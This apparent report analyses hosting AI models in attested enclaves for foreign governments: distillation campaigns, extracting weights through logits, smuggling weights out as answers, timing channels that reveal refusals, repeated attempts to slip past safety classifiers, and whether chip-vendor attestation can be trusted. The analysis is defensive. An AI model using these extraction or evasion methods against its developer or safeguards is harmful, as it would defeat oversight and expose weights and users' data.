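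Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had held more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to improve their own models. The same month, OpenAI told US lawmakers that DeepSeek was still trying to distil its models. Both claims are accusations by competitors. Anthropic said it had traced the accounts partly through network addresses and other metadata. An enclave would leave D some of that metadata but hide the wording of the prompts, which is often the best evidence that somebody is collecting training data.

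A limit on the number of answers would not help much against a customer as large as U. If each of those 16 million exchanges produced 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion tokens, which U's civil service generates in

16,000,000,000 ÷ 600,000 ≈ 26,700 seconds, or 7.4 hours

at its busiest rate. U could hide a distillation campaign of that size in ordinary government work. D's better protections are a contract that forbids training on the answers, a rule that the enclave returns only final answers without the reasoning, and a price that takes some copying into account.

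An interface that returns more than text can leak the weights themselves. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed this in 2024 in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. At each step a model gives every word in its vocabulary a score, which it calculates by multiplying a short internal list of numbers by a large final table of weights. Take a toy model with three words, an internal list of two numbers, a and b, and this final table:

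word 1: a

word 2: b

word 3: a + b

An outsider might see the scores (3, 5, 8), then (2, 1, 3), then (4, 4, 8). The third score is always the sum of the first two, so only two numbers vary freely. From this, the outsider learns that the internal list has two numbers and how the rows of the secret table are related. At the time, OpenAI's interface revealed enough about the scores for the researchers to recover the whole final tables of two of its older models, Ada and Babbage, up to a change of coordinates, for under $20. They also found the length of GPT-3.5 Turbo's internal list and estimated that recovering its table would cost under $2,000.

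This was one of many layers, and OpenAI changed its interface afterwards. In the running example, the loader should return text and no scores, and D can confirm from the measurement that it does.

### How far an output cap protects the weights

An intruder who takes over the serving software could try to smuggle out the weights disguised as answers. A cap on the data leaving the building would slow this down because the weights are so large. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up 8 trillion bits. If the vocabulary has 131,072 tokens, each token can carry at most 17 bits, since 2¹⁷ = 131,072. An account limited to a million tokens a day could carry 17 million bits a day:

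8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 17,000,000 ≈ 470,000 days, or almost 1,300 years.

For U's whole civil service, the same calculation gives a much less comfortable result:

600,000 tokens × 17 bits = 10.2 million bits per second

8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 10,200,000 ≈ 784,000 seconds, or about nine days.

Answers that used all 17 bits would look like random words, so a program that checks whether they read like normal text could catch the intruder or slow him down a lot. But he could compress the weights first. D should cap each account as well as the building, and keep both caps close to real demand.

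The cap works only if the intruder has no other way to get the weights out. It helps against a hacker who breaks into a neutral host's servers from abroad. But if H or U has the machines and can break the enclave, it can carry the weights out on a disk.

| What leaves | Who can use it | What the enclave changes |
|---|---|---|
| Size and timing of messages | H and network operators | Nothing; the software has to pad them |
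| Pattern of memory use | H | Hides the contents but not the addresses |
| Speed of answers from a shared cache | Other customers, or H with an account | Nothing by itself; attestation can confirm that the software separates customers |
| Account records | H, D and any company running a gateway | Nothing |
| Tool requests | The outside service | Nothing once they leave; approved software can limit where they go |
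| Answers used for distillation | U | Makes copying harder for D to notice |
| Weights disguised as answers | An intruder in the serving software | Makes it harder to replace the software, but not to exploit a bug in it |

### Enforcing rules on questions nobody can read

Developers forbid customers from using their models to build biological weapons or break into computer networks, and they read suspicious conversations to enforce this. If the enclave works, neither H nor D can read the conversations. Enforcement then depends on software inside the enclave and on what D and U allow that software to report.

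The most private option is a classifier, a smaller model that reads each question and answer and blocks those that break the rules, without needing to send anything out. U may still reveal that the model refused, because refusals tend to be short. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) used one GPU in a server to time reads from main memory while a language model ran on another. For models that refused briefly, they could tell refusals from normal answers with up to 95.5% accuracy. The method only works when the model keeps moving data between GPU and main memory, and it failed on a common production set-up with irregular traffic. H could get the same information more easily from the length of unpadded messages, so the padding has to cover refusals too.

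Refusal alone has a weakness from D's point of view. Suppose each disguised request for help with a weapon has a 1% chance of getting past the classifier. After 300 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

A developer that could read the traffic would notice the failed attempts and close the account. The enclave's software can count the attempts and close the account itself, but then D learns that somebody in U's government repeatedly asked about something forbidden.

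U and D could also agree on sealed logs. The enclave encrypts each conversation, and several parties hold parts of the key. A simple way to split a key is to draw a straight line whose height at zero is the secret. If the secret is 7 and the line rises by 3 each step, U gets the height at step one, 10. D gets 13 and a neutral inspector gets 16. Any two of them can draw the line and read off 7, while one height alone fits every possible secret. (Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that wraps around.)

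If any two of the three parts are enough to open U's log, D and the inspector could open it without U. If the rules also require U's part, U can block any investigation of itself. Either way, the log must be stored for years. H could copy the encrypted file and wait for the inspector's part to leak or for a friendlier government to take over the inspector's office. People outside the agreement may also seek the stored conversations. OpenAI, for example, had to produce 20 million user chats in its copyright case with The New York Times.

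Aggregate counts reveal less. Each week the enclave might report that the classifier blocked 40 questions about pathogens and 300 about hacking. D could still infer from a sudden rise that U is investigating an outbreak or a cyberattack. Adding random noise of around ten to each count would hide whether one official asked one question, but a campaign of 500 questions would remain visible. The noise also averages out if D gets too many reports. Over 100 reports, the typical error in the average count falls from ten to one. The choice of categories matters even more. A counter for "questions about steel tariffs" has no safety purpose and would let D's government see when U was preparing for talks.

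Flags sent out with the text are the most useful to D and the most dangerous for U. OpenAI has said it plans to encrypt ChatGPT messages so that even the company cannot read them, but it still wants automated checks that can pass the most serious cases to a small team of reviewers. For a government's traffic the number of mistakes would be a problem. Say U sends a million questions a day, ten of them break the rules, and the classifier catches nine but also flags one innocent question in 1,000:

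1,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = 1,000 innocent questions flagged

1,000 ÷ 9 ≈ 111 innocent questions for each real case.

D's reviewers would read about 1,000 innocent government questions every day, including many from U's biodefence laboratory and network security staff, whose legitimate work looks most like misuse.

A flag can serve for spying even when no text comes with it. Suppose D's government wants to know the highest steel tariff that U's draft would accept, a whole number from 0 to 31%. It has D add five rules to the classifier, each of which raises a flag for one yes-or-no question about the number, such as whether it is 16 or more. Five answers separate

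2⁵ = 32 possibilities,

so the five flags give away the exact figure. U can prevent this only if the measurement covers the classifier and its rules, and U's auditors approve every change to them.

| Option | What D learns | How somebody could use it to spy |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that only refuses | Nothing directly | By observing which answers are short |
| Sealed logs | Nothing until the agreed parties open them | By collecting enough parts of the key |
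| Aggregate counts | How often each rule applied | By choosing narrow categories |
| Flags without text | That a particular question matched a rule | By adding rules about U's secrets |
| Flags with text | The whole conversation | By widening the rules |

### The argument over oversight

D has good reasons to want more than refusals. By reading later prompts, OpenAI learned that the campaign against Japan's prime minister had apparently gone ahead after its model refused to help. Questions that look harmless individually can also be dangerous together, for example if twenty officials each ask about one step in making a pathogen. D needs examples of successful tricks to improve its classifier. If a state used the model to build a weapon, D's government and the public would hold D responsible, whatever the contract said about privacy.

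States also have more money and expertise for weapons programmes than any other users, so a developer should not exempt foreign ministries of defence from monitoring and should watch them more closely than students.

U can answer that D is not a neutral overseer. A court or intelligence service in D's country can demand anything D can read, and would most want the flagged conversations. No defence ministry would let a foreign company inspect its internal correspondence to check for lawbreaking. U has its own courts, inspectors and treaty obligations, and D has no obvious right to judge whether U's research into pathogens is defensive. The prospect of being read would also push officials towards a less capable model with no safeguards, which would not make anyone safer.

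U has the stronger case for ordinary ministries, whose questions about tariffs or pensions carry little risk of catastrophe, but D's is stronger where a single good answer could help kill many people. They could reasonably split the service accordingly. Most officials would use a model that refuses dangerous biology and hacking questions and reports only rough counts. The few laboratories that need those answers would have separate accounts, named staff and agreed inspections.

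### Proving that the safeguard ran

D might accept this split if it could be sure that the classifier checked every question. Attestation already provides most of that assurance. If the measurement covers the loader, the classifier and the rules, and the loader releases no answer until the classifier has approved it, D can use a valid report to confirm that the safeguard is in place, without seeing any question.

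The enclave can also produce evidence for later inspections. For each conversation, it computes a hash of the text and the classifier's decision. At the end of the day it combines the hashes in a tree, as a transparency log does, and sends D the signed root, which is 32 bytes long however many questions U asked. U keeps the text on its own computers, so unlike a sealed log, this method gives H and D no text to store or steal. If inspectors later have grounds to suspect a weapons programme, they can ask U for particular conversations and check them against the root. U cannot alter a conversation without changing its hash. U can refuse to hand one over, but the other parties would know.

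A valid receipt shows that the classifier ran, but the classifier can still be wrong, and a skilled user may be able to fool it. D also has to trust the chip that signs the receipts. If the machines are on U's territory, U could extract an attestation key with a $1,000 interposer, then run the model without the classifier and sign receipts that D would accept as valid.

Zero-knowledge proofs would remove that dependence. These are mathematical proofs that a calculation followed the agreed steps, and they reveal nothing about the data and require no trusted chip. They are far too slow for this job. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in 2024 that their system zkLLM could prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights in just under 15 minutes. If U's answers average 1,000 tokens, its civil service receives 600 of them per second at the busiest hour. With a classifier of that size and one 15-minute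 proof per answer, D would need

600 × 900 seconds = 540,000 proofs in progress at once.

D could instead ask for proofs on a random sample of answers. If U bypassed the classifier for 1% of its answers, a sample of 300 would include at least one of the bypassed answers about 95% of the time, provided U had to commit to all its answers before it knew which ones D would pick.

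## How far governments trust chip vendors' attestation

Apart from zero-knowledge proofs, every check described so far ultimately depends on a certificate from Intel, AMD or NVIDIA. All three companies are based in Santa Clara, California, so any government outside the United States has to decide how far it trusts both them and the US government, which can give them orders.

### What U takes on the vendor's word

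On an AMD server, U relies on AMD at nearly every step of attestation. AMD puts the secret seed in the chip, writes the firmware that signs the report and runs the service that issues the certificates. Shen and Qin, who extracted the seed from Milan chips, call the security processor and the hardware around it "completely proprietary black boxes". Intel and NVIDIA play similar roles for their own chips.

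AMD can probably do more than vouch for a chip's key. To get a certificate, U sends AMD's service the chip's identifier and its firmware version. That version combines three numbers from 0 to 255, so one chip could need

256³ = 16,777,216 certificates.

AMD probably keeps the seed, or something equivalent, and computes each key when somebody requests the certificate, rather than having computed all of these keys in the factory. This is an inference, but *Intel SGX Explained* (Costan and Devadas, 2016) describes Intel doing something similar. Intel kept a copy of one of the secrets in each SGX chip so that it could recognise the chip later. A vendor with such copies could sign a report in the name of any of its chips without physical access to it.

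U cannot rely on an official evaluation either. Governments often buy security products that a licensed laboratory has tested under the Common Criteria, an international scheme. According to ANSSI, none of the AMD, Arm or Intel platforms for confidential computing had undergone such a test by October 2025, and the scheme had no set of requirements for attested remote computing. Buyers had only the vendors' documentation and independent research.

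The vendors also answer to American law, and in August 2025 the US government agreed to buy about 10% of Intel. The main risk to U from AMD is a false signature. European governments worry most about the CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets American authorities demand data from providers under US jurisdiction wherever the data is stored, but that law matters less here because AMD does not hold U's data.

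In one well-known public case, a government demanded something close to a false attestation certificate. In February 2016 an American court ordered Apple to write and sign special iPhone software to help the FBI get into a dead attacker's phone. Apple refused, the FBI got in another way, and the government dropped the case before a higher court could rule on it. Signing one false certificate would take AMD much less work than writing that software would have taken Apple. No public evidence suggests that any government has asked a chip vendor for such a certificate, but an intelligence service would make the request in secret.

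### What a disloyal vendor could do

A vendor could plant a weakness in its chips, secretly certify a false key, or keep quiet about a flaw it knows of. U's chance of noticing differs in each case.

Anybody who examines a chip might find a planted weakness, but proving that somebody planted it is much harder. In 2006 the American standards agency NIST approved a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. A year later, two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose its constants could also have made a secret key for predicting its output, but they could not show that anybody had. NIST advised against using the generator only in 2013, after documents leaked by Edward Snowden pointed to the National Security Agency (NSA). The fault in AMD's Zen 5 random number instruction looks like an ordinary mistake, but it would look the same if an agency had asked for it.

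A false certificate would suit an operation against a single target. An American agency that wanted to pose as server 31 in H's building could generate a key on a laptop and have AMD certify it under server 31's identifier. U's computers would detect the difference if U's inspectors had recorded the server's real key when they visited. A forged certificate for Google was discovered this way in 2011, after intruders broke into the Dutch certificate company DigiNotar. The Chrome browser had Google's real keys built in and warned a user in Iran.

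U would find this check harder to keep up than Google did. Every firmware update gives an AMD chip a new key, and U cannot tell from the certificate alone whether that key came from server 31 or from the laptop. The inspectors would therefore have to return after each update. AMD also lets cloud providers sign reports with their own key instead of the chip's. U should refuse those reports, because their certificates name the provider and not the chip. If AMD has kept the seeds, it can compute server 31's real key without needing a false certificate, and U would see nothing unusual.

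Withheld flaws are the hardest to judge, because vendors have legitimate reasons for secrecy. Shen and Qin reported the first part of their Milan attack to AMD on 6 January 2026, and AMD asked them to keep it secret until 12 May, 126 days later. U can later use such dates to work out when it was at risk. But if AMD's own engineers find a flaw and tell only an intelligence service, U may never learn the dates.

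Governments openly collect information about security flaws. The United States has a published procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether its agencies report the flaws they find or keep them for their own use. Chinese rules in force since 2021 require makers of network products to report vulnerabilities to the industry ministry within two days.

| What the vendor does | What U could notice |
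|---|---|
| Plants a weakness | The flaw, if researchers find it, but hardly ever the intention |
| Certifies a false key for a listed chip | A changed key, if U recorded the real one and the firmware is the same |
| Signs with the chip's real key, from its own copy of the seed | Nothing |
| Withholds a flaw that outsiders reported | The delay, once somebody publishes the dates |
| Withholds a flaw that it found itself | Nothing, unless somebody else finds it too |

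### Crypto AG

A trusted vendor has betrayed its government customers before. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries, which used them for diplomatic and military messages. In February 2020 the Washington Post, the German broadcaster ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF revealed that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service had secretly bought the company in 1970 for $5.75 million. The Germans left in 1993 and the CIA in 2018. The owners had the company supply weakened machines to most customers and secure ones to some friendly governments.

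Crypto AG planted weaknesses in its products, and its customers mostly failed to notice. One of its engineers noticed and apparently repaired Syria's machines without permission. The company dismissed him in 1977 after the NSA complained that Syria's diplomatic messages had suddenly become unreadable.

Switzerland's neutrality made the company attractive to customers but did not protect them. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found in 2020 that the country's intelligence service had known about the arrangement since 1993. This is a reason to doubt that a vendor from a neutral country would settle the question of trust.

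The Soviet Union and China suspected that the company had links to the West, so they never bought its machines. The customers that lost most were governments such as Iran, India, Pakistan and several in Latin America. They were not close enough to Washington to get the secure version, and they either did not suspect the company or had no means to do without it.

### Why the vendors might still deserve trust

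Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues for trusting chip vendors in *Confidential computing* (2025). It accepts that a cloud provider and a hardware vendor could in theory collude, but judges that this would be extremely difficult to do and even harder to keep secret. It sees no technical reason not to use enclaves, and calls for their use in security-critical applications wherever possible and affordable.

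The Swiss view is surprising because Switzerland was home to Crypto AG, whose collusion with two foreign intelligence services stayed secret for decades. But today's chips differ from cipher machines in ways that support the Swiss view. Crypto AG sold a specialised product to customers who could not compare notes, while Intel, AMD and NVIDIA sell the same chips to banks, universities and rival governments. A weakness planted for U's benefit would also be in American companies' servers, where Chinese or Russian spies could find and use it. If the vendors were caught, they would lose customers all over the world.

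Outside researchers also look for flaws, and some, like Shen and Qin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, work for institutions in rival states. An American company that wanted to hide a weakness from Beijing would have to keep it from researchers like them, and from the European and American groups that found the other flaws.

This argument is strongest against a weakness built into every chip. It hardly applies to one false signature for one server, which only a few employees would know about and researchers would never get to examine. The Swiss paper also dates from May 2025, before WireTap, TEE.fail and DDRop showed how cheaply a host could break an enclave without the vendor's help. Those attacks reduce a hostile H's need to collude with the vendor. The vendor's loyalty matters most when H is a close partner of the United States, or when the agency that wants U's draft has no access to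 H's building and has to divert U's connection elsewhere.

### France and Germany

Few governments have said publicly whether they trust attestation signed by American chip vendors, but governments have published rules for cloud services that show which parts of the problem worry them. In a joint statement in November 2025, ANSSI and BSI (2025), the French and German cybersecurity agencies, warned that growing reliance on non-European technology significantly harms security, resilience and sovereignty.

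France has taken the clearest position. Its cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, runs SecNumCloud, a set of requirements that cloud providers must meet to earn a government label. Section 19.6 is meant to protect data from non-European law, mainly by limiting who can own the provider. The provider's head office must be in the European Union, and non-European shareholders may hold at most 24% each and 39% together. ANSSI states that confidential computing is not enough to meet this section, so a provider subject to American court orders cannot qualify by encrypting its memory.

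ANSSI is also sceptical of ready-made "confidential services", in which the provider runs its own software in an enclave. It argues that customers can never meaningfully attest such a service, so they should be as careful with it as with the ordinary version. Most governments would buy a hosted AI model in this form unless they negotiated for more.

The French rules are mainly about the operator. heise online's *BSI defines when a cloud is truly sovereign* reports that S3NS, a cloud that the French arms company Thales operates with Google, has earned France's SecNumCloud security label. Its servers almost certainly use American processors. France seems willing to accept American chips if a French company runs them, although ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, says users with highly sensitive data must also consider the whole hardware supply chain.

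In an announcement that Silicon Saxony (2026) republished, Germany's BSI warns of "cyber dominance", meaning that makers of digital products keep permanent access to their customers' systems and data. The announcement introduced C3A, a list of criteria for judging how independent a cloud service is. The criteria cover the provider's exposure to non-European law, and the stricter versions require every employee with access to the equipment to be an EU citizen living in Germany.

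One criterion requires the operator to be able to cut its links to the non-European parent company and continue without loss of security, and to test this every year. This would be awkward for any service that relies on American attestation. If a German host also cut its links to AMD, the service would still run, but it would no longer receive news of stolen keys or fixes for new flaws, so its attestation reports would become less reliable each month.

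BSI does not expect Germany to escape this dependence soon. Its vice-president, Thomas Caspers, told heise online that customers won't be able to run offerings such as Amazon's European cloud completely decoupled "for years to come". In heise online's *Digital dependency*, BSI's president, Claudia Plattner, calls it "unrealistic" to do everything domestically in the short term and says the state should make it possible to use foreign products safely. The European cloud association CISPE objects that BSI's C3A framework gives no protection against US laws and cements dependence on the big technology companies, according to heise online's *Criticism of BSI framework*.

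BSI's position on confidential computing is mixed. Its updated security catalogue for cloud providers, C5:2026, includes new criteria on the technology, which auditors will apply from June 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Office for Information Security adopted Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue*. However, SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) lists BSI among those who question how much the technology does for digital sovereignty. These positions are consistent if BSI regards enclaves as a useful safeguard that doesn't resolve the question of foreign control.

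In *Confidential Cloud Computing*, Germany's data protection authorities (the DSK) say that enclaves can add a great deal of security if nobody physically attacks the hardware. They want providers and manufacturers to state that assumption openly, because the benefit may disappear if the operator lets a third party near the machines.

### The European Union's four levels

The European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026 that would divide cloud services for public bodies into four levels of sovereignty. *Cloud*, an article in the German online magazine digital-magazin.de, gives the Commission's estimates of how much government data would need each of the lower three levels. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* describes the top level.

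| Level | Main requirement | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data stays in European data centres | 70% |
| 2 | No state outside the EU can switch the service off remotely | 20% |
| 3 | European ownership, control and staff | 9% |
| 4 | Full control of the supply chain, with no foreign interference (includes defence) | about 1% |

Attestation by American chip vendors is clearly compatible with level 1. It may not be compatible with level 2, because a vendor could disable the model by withdrawing its certificates. Level 4 seems incompatible with a root key held in California. These are inferences from the summaries of the levels, and the final text may treat chip vendors differently.

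European officials also disagree about whether a technical safeguard can make up for a foreign supplier. The *Franco-German Joint Paper on Digital Sovereignty* (2026) allows strength in one respect to compensate for weakness in another, depending on the context. The two governments want the most sensitive data to have both protection from foreign law and compulsory privacy-enhancing technology. The EU's existing framework for buying cloud services is stricter. According to arc42's *EU CSF*, a service's overall level is the lowest it reaches on any objective. A service that scores 4 for encryption, 4 for location and 1 for its supply chain would therefore be level 1 under the EU framework, though a ministry might accept it under the Franco-German approach.

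The act is still a proposal. The European Parliament's two negotiators presented a draft report on 11 November 2026, and Jones Day's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) gives late 2027 as the target for adoption. Under the proposal, each member state would decide which level each of its services needs. According to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026), the negotiators fear that this would encourage "label shopping". techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs* says they want a fixed European list instead.

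American companies object that the rules are discriminatory. A study funded by their trade association, CCIA Europe, estimates the cost at €115 billion over ten years, more than six times the Commission's upper estimate of €18 billion. ITPro's *EU can't afford sovereign cloud, research claims* adds that the association wants technical safeguards instead of rules about a company's origin and its employees' nationality. Enclaves are the obvious candidate, because an American cloud company using a working enclave would have only encrypted data to hand over if it received a CLOUD Act order. But the enclave's root of trust would also be American, so a customer who worries about American law would still depend on that law indirectly.

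Critics on the other side think the act is too weak. Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026) argues that the act treats reliance on foreign providers as an information security risk and will probably preserve the status quo. The same dispute helped stall an earlier EU cloud certification scheme, when European companies protested against plans to drop its ownership rules. Global Security Mag's *EUCS ensuring full transparency and protection for European cloud users* reproduces their warning that, without those rules, providers subject to American or Chinese law could earn the highest rating.

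### NVIDIA between Washington and Beijing

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a GPU designed to comply with American export limits. The regulator published no technical evidence, but cited American lawmakers who wanted exported chips to report their location and experts who had said that the technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

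NVIDIA denied that its chips contain any backdoor. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a 5 August essay, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, that such features would help hackers. The denial may well be true, but a Chinese customer had no way to confirm it. Later that month, Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had discouraged companies from using the H20, especially for work related to government or national security.

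US Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. As introduced, the bill would have required exporters to fit advanced chips with location checks within 180 days and to report chips found in the wrong place. In July, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring such checks. Congress had not passed the bill by the end of the year, but in December Reuters reported that NVIDIA had built optional software that would let customers track their chips' locations. Reuters also reported that the software draws on the GPUs' confidential computing features.

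Location checks of this kind usually work by timing. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the answer takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most

10 × 200 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometres away.

The same method would not be precise enough for U to make sure its questions reach H's data centre. If H's intelligence laboratory were 20 kilometres from the data centre, the round trip would take only 0.2 milliseconds longer, and ordinary network delays would hide the difference. Someone with a stolen attestation key could also answer from any convenient place.

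For NVIDIA's foreign customers, the politics may matter more than the precision. The attestation key that lets U check H's machine can also let the US government check who has the chip. A vendor that adds such a check under political pressure shows that its government can influence what the security hardware does, even though the check is publicly known and therefore not a backdoor. U has to allow for requests that are less public too.

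### Chinese enclaves

China's government began moving away from American processors before the H20 dispute. The Financial Times reported in March 2024 that new guidelines would phase Intel and AMD chips out of government computers in favour of processors on an approved list.

Chinese companies also make enclaves. Hygon sells server chips with a feature called China Secure Virtualization, which encrypts the memory of virtual machines much as AMD's equivalent feature does. Hygon's first processors used a design that AMD had licensed to a Chinese joint venture. The certificates lead to a Hygon root key instead of an American one, and the cryptography follows Chinese national standards. A Chinese ministry can therefore check an enclave without relying on a foreign signature.

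A Hygon server would give U the same problem with Beijing. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to support the state's intelligence work, so Hygon could hardly refuse a request to sign a false report. The American government put Hygon on its trade blacklist in 2019, which makes the chips a risky choice for any host that also wants to buy from NVIDIA. Western researchers have published far fewer attacks on Hygon's enclaves than on AMD's, but that is probably because few of them have the chips, and it isn't evidence of better security.

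### Who is likely to trust what

How far a government trusts a chip vendor's attestation is likely to depend on its relations with Washington and on what it wants to send. European policy already sorts data by sensitivity, and France and Germany expressly exclude defence and national security from their joint paper. A trade draft loses most of its value once the talks are over, whereas classified files may need protection for decades. *Anforderungen und Empfehlungen für eine sichere verteilte Verarbeitung schützenswerter Informationen* (2026), from the Swiss cybersecurity agency BACS, notes that some information needs protection for as long as it exists.

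| | Routine administration | Sensitive, such as the trade draft | Classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close allies of the United States | Accept American attestation (inferred from the EU's proposed level 1) | Accept the chips but restrict who operates them (documented for France) | Use dedicated buildings under their own control (documented for Australia) |
| Non-aligned states | Accept it for lack of a better choice (inferred) | Accept it together with a treaty, or split the work (inferred) | Keep the data at home (inferred) |
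| Rivals | Replace American chips where they can (documented for China) | Avoid American chips (documented for China's guidance on the H20) | Refuse (inferred) |

In 2024 Australia, a very close ally of the United States, announced that Amazon would build a cloud for its top secret information, at a cost of at least two billion Australian dollars. The government was willing to rely on an American company, but it insisted on purpose-built data centres in Australia rather than sending the data abroad and relying on attestation.

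Non-aligned states have published very little policy on this. Most have no processor industry, and refusing to trust any foreign chip would mean doing without the best models. Crypto AG's customers were in a similar position. The sensible response is to consider what would happen if Washington read each document. U's negotiators could safely send the trade draft to an enclave with an American root of trust if the talks are with a country that Washington has no wish to help. They should keep it at home if the talks are with the United States or one of its close partners.

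The Commission's proposal would make such judgements official for Europe. Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services* reports that the Commission could name third countries whose providers qualify for level 3 under certain conditions. Trust would then depend on the Commission's decision about a country's laws and conduct, and it could presumably reverse that decision if relations worsened.

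### Embassies for data

Some states rely on law instead of chip vendors' attestation. In 2017 Estonia agreed with Luxembourg to keep copies of important government databases in a Luxembourg data centre, with immunity similar to an embassy's. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the rooms or seize the servers without Estonia's consent.

In Computer Weekly's *G42 introduces Digital Embassies framework for sovereign AI*, G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, describes agreements between governments under which a state's own laws would apply to its data and systems wherever the machines are. Another G42 product, Greenshield, is meant to turn those laws into technical controls on access, data handling and auditing. G42 already has computing clusters in North America, Europe and the United Arab Emirates, and expects a planned campus in the Emirates to serve about half the world's population.

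A treaty can address some dangers that an enclave cannot. H can promise not to switch off U's machines, to give notice before it ends the service, and to exempt U's data from H's courts. If H breaks one of these promises, U can usually tell, and can retaliate. H can also agree to let U's own guards watch the servers, which would protect better against an interposer than anything the chip vendors have announced.

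A promise not to read the draft is much weaker, because U would probably never find out if H broke it. Diplomatic law had long forbidden host states to enter embassies, but the Soviet Union still built listening devices, discovered in the 1980s, into the structure of the new American embassy in Moscow. An enclave would at least force H to attack the hardware deliberately. H could no longer claim that an administrator had come across the draft by accident, and more people would have to know about the operation.

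A treaty between U and H also does not bind the vendor's government, which has not signed it. That government is closely involved in G42's case, because the company works with Microsoft, which is subject to the CLOUD Act, and needs American export licences for its most advanced chips. U would also need a promise from Washington to cover the root of trust, for example that it will not make a vendor certify false keys or withhold certificates from U's servers. U could notice if the certificates stopped coming, but a false signature made with a chip's real key would leave no trace, so U would have to rely entirely on good faith for that half of the promise.

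## Ways to depend less on a single vendor and a single host

A treaty leaves U relying on promises it cannot check. U would need fewer such promises if engineers closed the security gaps in the chips, if rival vendors each held part of a secret, if several states jointly guarded the servers, or if a machine could answer the trade ministry's question without decrypting it.

### Counters for server memory

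DDRop works because the processor cannot tell old encrypted data from new. Intel's first enclaves prevented this with a tree of counters. Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*, a paper that Intel first published in 2021, explain why the company left the tree out of its server chips. Each extra level of the tree protects eight times as much memory. Going from 512 megabytes to a terabyte means protecting 2,048 times as much:

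8³ = 512 and 8⁴ = 4,096, so the tree needs four more levels.

Each level of the tree can require the processor to access memory again, which slows the program, so Intel removed the tree. Johnson and colleagues say that the encryption in the server version protects against someone who sees the encrypted data once, but not against someone who watches it change.

A server that runs a model on GPUs may not need a terabyte of fully protected memory. The weights are in the GPUs nearly all the time, and the text of a 100-page draft takes up less than a megabyte. A vendor could put the old tree over 512 megabytes and keep in that space everything H might exploit, including the keys, the address tables, the measurement, U's text and the loader's own code. D would have to shrink the loader to fit and send the weights through in pieces.

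This needs new chips, and *TEE Anchor* calls waiting for a robust hardware fix unrealistic as of 2026. Some current chips have Intel's stronger integrity mode, but De Meulemeester and colleagues showed that it still lets H forge a measurement. Even with new chips, U and D would still have to trust the vendor, and the weights would still be unencrypted in the memory of GPUs like the H100.

Intel already protects another exposed connection, the link between two processors in a server, with encryption, integrity checks and replay protection. This works because the processors at both ends can count messages. An ordinary memory module has no processor to count them, but a module with its own security chip could. U would then have to trust the module's maker too.

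### Looking for interposers at start-up

Checking a server's memory at startup is much cheaper than redesigning the memory. On Intel's servers, trusted firmware checks at every start that no two protected addresses lead to the same place in memory. The hardware also uses a spare bit in error-correcting memory to mark data that an enclave wrote. If the enclave later reads data without that mark, the processor treats this as an attack and disables SGX.

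AMD released a similar firmware check after the BadRAM attack of 2024, in which a doctored memory module reported a false size to the server. According to AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*, a virtual machine can check whether its server has the fix. AMD also recommends modules that lock the chip that reports their size. U should demand both, since they cost almost nothing.

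These checks stop only an attacker whose equipment misbehaves from the start. According to Keysight, the Battering RAM board grounds two of the wires that carry memory addresses only after the checks are over. Repeating the checks every minute would not help much against DDRop, because H selects which writes to discard and could let the test data through while discarding the one write it cares about.

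### Open designs for the root of trust

Two projects publish designs for the part of a chip that holds its identity and checks its firmware. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started Caliptra in 2022 as a block that chip makers can build into larger processors. Google started OpenTitan in 2019 with partners including lowRISC, the non-profit company in Cambridge, England, that manages it. OpenTitan also exists as a separate security chip.

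Open designs remove the secrecy that lets design mistakes survive. If outsiders had been able to read the design of AMD's Milan processors, they might have found the permanent flaw in the signature check before the factory made any chips. Academics do study open designs. For example, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) cites a security verification of OpenTitan.

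U would still have to trust the factory to build the chip to the published design, and trust whoever puts in the secret keys and signs the certificates. Johnson and colleagues confirm, for example, that Intel uses its own copy of each processor's root key to work out the key that it certifies. A server with several processors generates shared keys at random during first setup, then sends them to a registration service, which issues the certificates. The owner can switch to a different service by deleting the keys and starting again. A group of states could in principle run such a service, if Intel helped it to recognise genuine processors. But the service receives a copy of the keys, so its staff could forge reports just as Intel's could.

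Neither project covers memory encryption or the GPU. A separate security chip also adds a connection that H can tap. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry's standards body for such chips, has drafted advice on this risk in *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers* (2026).

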